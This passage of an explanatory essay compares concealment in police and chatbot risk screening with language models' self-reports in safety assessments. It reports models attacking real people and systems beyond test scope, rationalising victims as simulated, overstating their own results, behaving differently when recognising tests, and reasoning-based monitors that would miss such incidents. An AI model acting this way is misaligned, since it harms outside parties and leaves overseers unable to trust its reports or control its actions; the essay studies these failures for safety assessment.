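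Refitting does not solve the problem if some groups withhold more than others. The 1,000 people might consist of two groups of 500, each with 50 in danger. Nobody in the first group withholds a true "yes", but in the second group 80% of the people whose true answer is "yes" withhold it, perhaps because their visas depend on their partners. Overall withholding is still 40%, so the refitted tool gives the same estimates as before.

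| Group and answer | People | In danger | Actual risk | Refitted tool's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open group, "yes" | 85 | 40 | 47% | 35% |
| Open group, "no" | 415 | 10 | 2.4% | 6.0% |
| Frightened group, "yes" | 53 | 8 | 15% | 35% |
| Frightened group, "no" | 447 | 42 | 9.4% | 6.0% |

The tool is correct on average but wrong for all four sets of people. Among people who say no, it overestimates the risk to those in the open group and underestimates the risk to those in the frightened group. An overall accuracy check would not reveal this, because the errors cancel out.

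Developers could add group membership to the tool so that its predictions match the actual risks in the table. But its AUC among frightened people would be only 0.53, because their answers contain so little information. It could not distinguish the 42 people in danger who said no from the 405 safe people who said no. The police also may not know which group someone belongs to, since they do not usually record whether a person fears deportation.

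Adding group membership as a predictor could even make matters worse if the group's members also report fewer later assaults. In the data that Turner and colleagues used, officers gave a high-risk grade to 5.6% of the partner-abuse victims they recorded as Asian, but only 3.5% had serious harm on record within the next year. For victims recorded as European, the figures were 4.3% and 4.4%. Officers may have overestimated the danger to Asian victims, protected them more effectively, or heard about fewer of the later assaults. The model did not use ethnicity as a predictor, but a tool that did might, if trained on these records, rate Asian victims as needing less protection.

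## Do people tell AI systems that they are in danger?

A chatbot can't look around a home or question a neighbour. Its evidence is mostly what the user types, so a user who hides danger may leave it with none. But some people tell a chatbot things they tell no one else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who, before her death, told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts she had not shared with her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

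### Are people more open with a machine?

The best-known experiment dates from 2014, before modern chatbots. Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California had a virtual human, a computer-generated character, interview 239 adults the way a clinic interviews new patients. Hatmaker explains in *Study shows you’re more honest with a virtual doctor* that the researchers told half the participants that only a computer was involved. Those who believed this were less afraid of disclosing things and spoke more openly, according to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* The researchers attributed this to "the sense that no one is observing or judging".

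Everyone in the experiment talked to a virtual character, so the experiment tested whether people speak more freely when they think no human is listening, not whether they speak more freely to a machine than to a human interviewer. A chatbot that can alert a parent or pass a conversation to human reviewers does not offer the privacy that seems to have led people to speak more freely.

Later research has not shown that people generally tell machines more than they tell humans. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled nine studies of how much people disclosed about themselves to a computer agent and to a human in the same role. The average difference was almost zero, at 0.025 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.16 in favour of the human to 0.21 in favour of the machine. If 10% of people would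 admit something to a human, that interval means between about 7% and 14% would admit it to a machine. The result doesn't rule out a benefit as small as the one from computer questionnaires about abuse. The studies in the wider review date from 2003 to 2024, so most used older technology than today's language models.

In one experiment, people seemed less willing to confide in a chatbot than in a doctor they could see. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental-health consultation that ends with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor by text and 3.85 with a chatbot. Alsaad and colleagues write in the abstract that people were less willing to disclose to chatbots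 than to humans, but the difference between the chatbot and the doctor by text was not statistically significant.

Another problem with that comparison is that many of the participants texting a doctor apparently did not believe they were. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they had chatted with a machine, and the doctor group averaged 5.12, compared with 5.92 for the chatbot group. Participants also did not have to disclose anything real.

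PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a smaller experiment that collected real answers. Its 22 adult participants each talked to the same chatbot twice, once under the name "Chatbot D12" and once as a human research assistant called Sam, and they disclosed more to "Sam". The topics were mild, such as work and social life, so people may have been making an effort for a person rather than overcoming any fear.

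Other studies are more encouraging. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human when the questions covered money, crime and violence. *Disclose with Care* (2026) found that many of its 188 participants overshared in a chatbot interview on a sensitive topic. When they could edit the transcript with an AI's help, they left fewer personal details. The study had no human interviewer for comparison, so it cannot show that people would have told a person less.

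The evidence does not support assuming that people will tell a chatbot more of the truth. It also comes largely from volunteers who had little to lose by answering, unlike a mother who fears losing her children or a teenager who fears a call to her parents.

### How a chatbot looks for danger

The simplest way to find out whether people are in danger is to ask them. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* tested software that estimates from people's written answers how much support they need. Adding an explicit question about suicide made the estimates significantly better, because people often don't raise the subject themselves. Some of the gain came from the test's design, since the therapists who set the correct answers had just assessed each person's suicidality.

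People can also lie when asked directly. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* describes an AI system that interviews patients before treatment. To allow for this, the system also infers risk from the patient's medical history, including painful illness, poor sleep and past self-harm. A patient who denies being suicidal may still mention that she hasn't slept for a week. But these problems are far more common than suicide, so this approach will flag many people who are in no danger.

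A general chatbot is usually helping with something else, such as homework or a job application, and does not begin by asking about suicide. Developers instead run classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, over the conversation. If a classifier detects signs of acute distress, the system can change how it responds, for example by giving the number of a crisis line. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun sending such conversations to models that reason for longer before answering, because those models followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

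Since May 2026, adult users of ChatGPT have been able to name another adult for OpenAI to contact (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The contact must first accept the role. If the monitoring software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that it is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that mentions self-harm came up but includes nothing the user wrote.

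This resembles a police risk assessment, with software in place of the first officer and a reviewer in place of the supervisor. The reviewers see only what the software passes to them, so they can remove false alarms but cannot find the cases it missed. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's systems have sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious a conversation was. In these cases the user disclosed the danger, but the software misjudged it.

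### How many users show signs of suicidal intent?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Platformer reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

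OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Unlike its figure for users, this one includes implicit signs. The company defined what counts as a sign, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and applied them to real conversations. It warns that these initial results could change substantially as its methods improve.

The warning is justified because even a tiny rate of false alarms can distort the count of something so rare. Suppose a detector flags 0.15% of 800 million users and catches 80% of those who do write about suicidal plans or intent. The correction formula used earlier for police questionnaires then gives very different totals depending on how many other users the detector flags by mistake. These error rates are hypothetical because OpenAI did not publish the real ones with its estimates.

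| Other users flagged by mistake | True share of users | Number of people | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19% | 1.5 million | 100% |
| 0.05% | 0.13% | 1.0 million | 67% |
| 0.10% | 0.06% | 0.5 million | 33% |

Two-thirds of a detector's flags here would be wrong even if its specificity were 99.9% and nobody concealed anything.

Even a perfect detector of explicit signs would undercount people in danger, because some users only hint at it and others ask for help with something unrelated, such as a spreadsheet, and never mention it. In the Dutch survey described earlier, 5% of adults had seriously thought about suicide in the past year. That figure can't be compared directly with 0.15%, because it covers thoughts as well as plans, and a year instead of a week. But it suggests that many people with suicidal thoughts will not appear in the count.

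OpenAI also did not report what later happened to the users, so nobody can calculate from its figures how many people who died had been flagged. The company gave separate estimates for psychosis or mania (0.07% of weekly users) and for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (0.15%), but none for domestic abuse.

### Hints, stories and partial accounts

Language models can often recognize danger in a written description. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both now old, short cases based on participants' own experiences. Both models usually identified the kind of risk and largely agreed with the participants about its severity. They did worse on suicidality than on partner violence or substance misuse, possibly because an account of abuse usually describes what somebody did, while suicidal intent may appear only as a mood.

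The participants had already decided to tell their stories, so these cases test whether a model can understand a disclosure, not whether it can get someone to make one. Unlike a fixed questionnaire, though, a chatbot can ask follow-up questions. It could have asked the English victim who balked at the word "constantly" how often the harassment happened.

In ordinary use, the signs of danger may be spread over hours or weeks. A question about medicine doses looks harmless unless the same person wrote the day before that she couldn't go on. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes a model writes about earlier conversations, which the system keeps for a limited time. In the company's tests, changes to ChatGPT's training and policies improved safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 50% within long conversations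 and by 39% across separate conversations.

These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements. OpenAI also designed the test conversations, and people who are hiding their intentions may not hint at them in the ways its staff expected.

The format of a test can also affect its result. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* that pasting a user's earlier messages into one prompt differs from holding a real conversation, because it packs the information together and removes the model's earlier replies. A model might detect a pattern in a list of six worrying messages but miss it when long exchanges about other things separate them.

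Requests for fiction are even harder to interpret, because a user who asks for a scene in which a character plans her suicide may be a novelist, or may be describing herself in the only way she can bear to. If the chatbot treats every such request as a disclosure, it will insult many writers and probably discourage some frightened users from hinting. Gently asking whether the story is about the user is a reasonable compromise, but she may say no even if it is.

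### When somebody else may see the conversation

If a woman describes her partner's violence to a chatbot, he may later be able to read the whole conversation on her phone, whereas answering a police officer in private leaves no record there. A woman whose partner monitors her movements and messages therefore has good reason to say little, or to say the abuse is happening to "a friend". Deleting the history protects her but also removes the earlier messages that would have shown the abuse getting worse.

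Trusted Contact avoids some of these dangers because it is optional and the user chooses the contact, though a controlling partner could still insist on being chosen. Having that choice should make the feature less frightening than a visit from the emergency services. But people who most want to keep their suicidal thoughts secret seem the least likely to sign up.

Teenagers may have less choice about whether their parents learn that they could be in danger. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive notifications in a limited set of high-risk situations. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) said the company was adding notifications about eating disorders.

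The charity Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's parent alerts by having adults pose as teenagers. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that testers discussed self-harm, suicide or an eating disorder on new linked accounts, sometimes for up to an hour, without triggering an alert. The wider testing produced four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) gives a lower count. Neither count is a detection rate, because not every prompt warranted an alert.

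The testers had been explicit, so concealment cannot explain the missing alerts. In *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported OpenAI's reply that linking accounts and activating the alerts can take several hours, so most of the tests may have ended too soon. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alert.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's full report, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, suggests that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager says. The results fit that explanation, but four alerts are too few to establish it. Older accounts had also had more time to finish activating, which could explain the pattern instead. Under either explanation, an alert is less likely when a teenager first discloses a crisis on the evening her parents link the accounts.

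ChatGPT's advice inside the chat also changed. For prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for crisis resources, Fowler reports that it named a hotline in 33% of responses before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a medical or mental-health professional fell from 68% to 58%. ChatGPT did tell teenagers more often to talk to an adult they trust, but that doesn't help teenagers who have no such adult.

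### Do alerts make people say less?

These tests measured whether alerts arrive. The testers were following a plan and had nothing to fear from a parent, so the tests could not show whether teenagers who know about the alerts hide more.

Two studies suggest that some people will conceal danger from AI systems. Many participants in Knorr and Ammerman's phone study understated or hid suicidal thoughts, often to avoid a call from the research team. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of American respondents considered chatbot data sensitive, and they generally objected to companies sharing it, regardless of the recipient or purpose. That survey covered data sharing in general, and people might make an exception for saving a life.

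If a teenager stops mentioning suicide to a chatbot so that her parents won't be alerted, she would also lose the chatbot's help, because nothing would prompt it to give her a hotline number or avoid a dangerous answer. But an alert that reaches a kind and competent parent could do far more good than anything the chatbot writes.

A drop in talk of suicide after parents link an account could mean that the teenager feels better, has learned to keep quiet or has opened a second account. Comparing messages from before and after would not show which. A better test would introduce alerts at randomly chosen times for different families and give all the teenagers the same anonymous survey. If those with alerts wrote less about suicide to the chatbot but reported just as many suicidal thoughts in the survey, the alerts would probably be silencing them.

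### From stated age to predicted age

A teenager can avoid both the alerts and the other protections by claiming to be an adult. Since January 2026, OpenAI has therefore used a model to predict whether a user is under 18, instead of relying only on the age users give. The Youth AI Safety Institute says the model considers the account's age, the times of day it is active, usage patterns, conversation topics and the user's stated age. An adult mistaken for a teenager can prove their age with a selfie, which an outside company checks, according to *OpenAI begins rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT*.

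Predicted age is a form of corroboration because it draws on the user's behaviour as well as what they say. It also replaces one kind of error with two, since the system can miss teenagers and misclassify adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are teenagers. A model that recognizes 90 of the teenagers and misclassifies 5% of the adults would put 135 people in the teen version, including 45 adults.

OpenAI gave no error rate when it announced ChatGPT for Teens. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed unknowns at launch that included the detection of false ages, how often alerts fail, and how long they take to arrive.

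The institute then tested this for a week, with testers using accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts that mentioned things like puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even when they wrote repeatedly that they were 13 and the chatbot's reply acknowledged it.

A few test accounts are not enough to estimate an error rate, and new accounts run by adult testers may lack the history and daily patterns of use that the model relies on. The system's failure to act on explicit statements is harder to excuse. It resembles the failure at the Chicago hospital, where an old "yes" about a suicide attempt was on record but did not prompt a new assessment.

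### Judging a user and judging a product

An alert about one teenager is useful only if it identifies her. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers in general needs only totals, so they can use anonymous surveys or list experiments. They can also use scripted tests like Common Sense Media's. With a script, the testers know what the "user" disclosed, so any missed alert is the product's failure. But real teenagers may express distress in ways no adult would think to script.

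A single well-documented complaint can reveal a fault that the developer had missed, but complaints are less useful for measuring how common harm is. A user who has come to depend on a chatbot may not think of it as harmful, and someone who has died cannot complain. A rise in complaints could mean only that the product has more users or has been in the news.

Figures from real use also have problems. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI said in its first report on teenage users that nearly half of those who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes. Some of them would have stopped anyway, but nobody can tell how many without comparing them to a similar group that saw no reminder.

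As with risk questionnaires, growing concealment can look like an improvement. If a new alert scares a fifth of openly suicidal users into hiding their thoughts, the number of users counted as suicidal falls by 20%, although nobody is safer.

Missed hints can distort measures of how well a chatbot responds. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut undesirable responses to conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. A company has to find the relevant conversations before it can calculate such a rate. If the detector and the chatbot overlook the same hints, the user gets an ordinary answer when she needed help, and the statistics omit the conversation.

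## What is a language model's account of itself worth in a safety assessment?

A developer that wants to know whether a language model is dangerous can ask the model. The model is then the respondent, and its answers about its own behaviour, aims, knowledge or states are called model self-reports.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' written reasoning called the targets simulated, so Anthropic said the models seemed to believe they were. After a fuller investigation, it wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Anthropic, as the assessor, made this mistake partly because it was trying to disclose the incidents quickly.

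### Where assessors use a model's own account

Before a release, researchers may interview a model about its aims, or about its welfare in case it has any. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. After an incident, researchers can cut off the record at a chosen moment, insert a question and see how the model answers.

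Assessors also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. They often use it as a self-report, though strictly it isn't one, because nobody has asked the model a question. Finally, a model that has worked for hours usually writes a summary of what it did, and a busy person may read only that.

A summary of finished work can be compared with the files, while an answer about welfare has almost nothing to be compared with.

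### Why a model is not a frightened witness

A woman who conceals an assault from the police knows what happened, fears the consequences of reporting it and decides to keep quiet. A model can give a false answer without any of this. If developers train a model by rewarding calm, cooperative answers to questions about being shut down, it will give such answers more often, whatever it would do if someone tried to shut it down. Whether a model can feel fear is an open question, but an assessor can see why the answer might be wrong without settling it.

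A "yes" also means less from a model than from a person. Safe people rarely tell the police they are in danger, but a model may say "yes" because the question suggested it. Eleos AI, which studies AI welfare, interviewed Claude Opus 4 before its release and found that the model's statements about its own consciousness and welfare changed dramatically with the context of the conversation (*Why model self-reports are insufficient*, 2025).

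The police can also follow thousands of victims and count how many of those who said "no" later came to harm. A developer has only a few models to assess, and every copy of a model has the same learned weights, so 1,000 answers from one model come, for most purposes, from a single respondent. Nobody knows how many dangerous models would answer "no", because there is no large group of models known to be dangerous.

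Unlike the police, researchers can return a model to an earlier point, change one fact and ask again, and the model will not remember the first attempt. They can also let it carry on with its task and compare its actions with its answer.

### Answers that move towards the desirable

In an early demonstration, *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models an ordinary personality questionnaire and varied how many questions they received at once. With more questions, a model could more easily recognize a personality test, and its answers became more extraverted and less neurotic. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to take an average person to about the 88th percentile.

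Those models are now old, and the experiment could not show which set of answers was closer to how they behaved. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that the traits models reported did not reliably predict how they behaved in tasks. Telling a model to adopt a certain personality changed its answers as intended but had little or no consistent effect on its behaviour.

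Anthropic found a newer example while investigating the most serious of its incidents, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside machines installed the package. Researchers replayed the record and asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, and in 27% when they described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

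This resembles the difference between soldiers' answers on named and anonymous forms, and Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people. But the soldiers answered the same questions on both forms. Calling a question private may imply that there is something to confess, which could lead a suggestible respondent to admit more. Anthropic does not consider the effect large.

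### How much can a model observe of itself?

Even a perfectly honest model could report only what it can detect about itself. To test what a model can detect, Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Lindsey knew which concept was there and so could check the answer. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept.

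A "yes" in this experiment is therefore strong evidence that a concept is present, but a "no" divides the odds by only 1.25, because the model misses four out of five planted concepts. The planted concepts were also simple, and a model that can name one may still be unable to tell why it chose a particular action.

The investigation of Mythos 5 suggests that a task can distort how a model interprets evidence. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the record, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this in its reasoning after about 1% of its actions. After 72% it had called the results part of a simulation, and after the remaining 27% it had not addressed the question.

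The comparison is a little unfair, because researchers asked the copies directly but didn't ask the model during the task. But even when the model addressed the question in its reasoning, it almost always gave the wrong answer. This looks more like minimization than concealment. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Tools for reading its internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, though these tools can produce false explanations.

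### What explanations leave out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models mention what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

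A model's failure to mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that it did not use the hint. If hints had determined half of Claude's answers, and Claude never mentioned a hint that had not influenced it, 43% of the explanations that mentioned no hint would still have come with answers that depended on one. Both models date from early 2025, and later ones may disclose more, but Anthropic still warns that models do not always write down everything relevant to their decisions.

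A model's final output can also be less candid than its reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading compared with its chain of thought.

A model's reports on its finished work have the same weakness. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. The models may have misjudged their own experiments or learned to write reports that readers reward. Measuring the results exposed the error without establishing its cause.

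### What Mythos 5 said about an attack and what it did

In a separate incident in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test conducted by UK AISI. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the institute had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people or organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that security staff discovered the problem when they noticed unusual data leaving the research systems, not because the model told them.

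Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. On a long task, software periodically replaces the record of the model's earlier work with a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the internet connection was real. The researchers either let the model continue for up to 50 steps or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

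With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. They then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

The model's answers about harm were correct, so this failure differs from a victim's false "no". A correct answer does not show that the model will act on it, just as a police recruit may know that a form requires 27 questions and still skip most of them at a victim's door. The researchers suggest that the model's training may have affected its answers to direct questions more than its conduct on long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about its training needed to test this.

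Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven that did not attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

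Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often cited a file in the project with instructions for AI coding assistants, although plenty of real programmers keep such files. The team listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that would let the task continue. If the model had only been bad at weighing evidence, some of its mistakes should have favoured the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the goal of finishing the task influenced the conclusion.

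### One question, several answers

Anthropic's investigation of its own incident found a similar gap between what the model wrote and what it did. Researchers added evidence that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the malicious package. The share of samples in which its reasoning mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the test stayed at about 45%.

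The model's answers also changed over time. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had chosen its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by the 250th of its 1,881 actions and to nearly zero when it published the package, at around action 1,400, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. An assessor who asked only once, at the moment of greatest harm, would almost certainly have received a reassuring reply.

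Pressing the model did not help much. When it conceded some chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the concession and insisted everything was simulated, and it stopped or did less in only 7%. The contradiction shows that at least one answer was wrong, but not which one, or whether either matched anything inside the model.

The wording of the question also affected the reply. "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Some inconsistency may therefore come from misunderstanding or from leading questions.

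Instructions worked better when they were recent. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when a reminder about the limits of the task came last, but stopped only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. This may help explain the gap in the UK AISI replay. A direct question makes harm the immediate subject, while a fact in a long summary has less influence on a model that is already carrying out a plan.

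### What happens when a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change what it says or does. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a safety test may behave differently in ordinary use. Its test result is then a poor guide to how it will behave there, even if every answer it gave was true.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time. A dangerous model fails 80% of the time if it doesn't recognize the test, and always passes if it does. With these invented numbers, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2% if a dangerous model would never recognize the test, and to about 7% if it would recognize it half the time. If it would always recognize the test, a pass leaves the chance at about 10%.

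| How often a dangerous model recognizes the test | Sensitivity | A pass divides the odds of danger by | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.80 | 4.8 | 2.3% |
| Half the time | 0.40 | 1.6 | 6.6% |
| 90% of the time | 0.08 | 1.03 | 9.7% |

Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and looked at the main reason it gave when it did not try.

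| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
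| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that the task was a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment rather than from recognizing the test.

Researchers also use self-reports to measure evaluation awareness. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the exercise as an alignment test 45% of the time. It may have recognized the test more often than it wrote down, or the question may have prompted it to work out an answer it had not considered.

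A model can also recognize that its surroundings are simulated without realizing that the test concerns its alignment. This can make the model look worse than it is, since attacking a simulated person hurts nobody. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise treating such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also called real victims simulated.

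Safety tests can fail for reasons other than a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave, and the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no permitted solution. Even a completely candid model would not have made up for that missing test.

### What METR could rule out

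Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. It claims that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, based partly on the company's alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on their alignment training or the safeguards around them. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have been detected.

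The estimated risk can therefore be low even when the evidence about misalignment is weak, just as a woman can be safer while her partner is in prison, whatever she tells the police. This reassurance stops holding as models become more capable. It also depends partly on the model's behavior, because a model that recognizes a test of its abilities could perform below them.

The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their verdict applies to the evidence they saw and does not show that the models were misaligned.

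METR (2026) had similarly questioned, months earlier, whether an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 would detect problems in a model that recognizes tests. It drew some reassurance from the weeks the model had already spent in public use. Public use is good evidence because most of it isn't a test, but it reveals only the harm that someone notices.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the field has no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. It is hard to tell from outside whether a developer's training has improved a model or only taught it to do well on alignment tests. If developers train on the interview answers they later use as evidence, those answers will become more reassuring even if the model's behavior stays the same.

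### The case for asking anyway

A model's account can still reveal something its conduct does not. In the simulated tasks, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code, so their records looked equally good. But GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope. These reasons may be incomplete, and many runs contained a mix of them, but they suggest testing GPT-5.5 again on an easier target, where an assessor can observe what it does.

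A model's unwelcome statements deserve more weight than its welcome ones when training favours the welcome ones. A stated plan to sabotage a project is a good reason to investigate, although the model may be playing a role or following a leading question. A promise not to sabotage the project is weaker evidence, because a safe model would make it and so would a dangerous one trained to give reassuring answers.

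Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they could not have understood their incident without the model's reasoning. These are good arguments for reading a model's account but weaker ones for believing it, since familiarity with a source does not make it accurate, and Mythos 5's own account misled Anthropic in July. Replaying the record with altered evidence corrected the mistake because that method measured what the model did.

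Critics of self-reports can fairly reply that busy organizations will not use them so carefully, because a fluent explanation is quick to read and easy to quote, while a replay takes days. Even an automated check can depend too much on the model's account. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which relied on written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, although others that block dangerous actions as they happen would have caught it. Developers could reduce the danger by counting a reassuring answer towards a release decision only if they had tested how often such answers are wrong, for example on models in which they had planted a trait.

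A model's claims about itself are hardest to check when they concern its welfare. An assessor can quickly check whether a model has finished a task, but no accepted measurement can show whether it is content. Ignoring a model's claim to be content could mean neglecting a being that can suffer, while accepting it would let a developer settle the matter by training the model to say it is happy.

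## Which corrections carry over from people to language models?

An assessor who distrusts a victim's answers can make it safer to answer honestly, look for other evidence or ask in a different way. Since 2025, researchers have tried versions of all three on language models. Some compare their methods to a confessional or a tip line, but the parallels below with victims, patients and soldiers do not come from their papers.

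### Removing the penalty for honesty

Some patients don't disclose suicidal thoughts because an honest answer could put them in hospital. Training can give a language model a similar habit. In reinforcement learning, a model's answers are scored, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. If answers that admit to a shortcut score worse than answers that hide it, the model becomes more likely to hide shortcuts.

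OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate report, or confession, after its answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A second model scores the report only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. If the model cheats on a test and admits it, it keeps the reward for the test and earns another for the admission.

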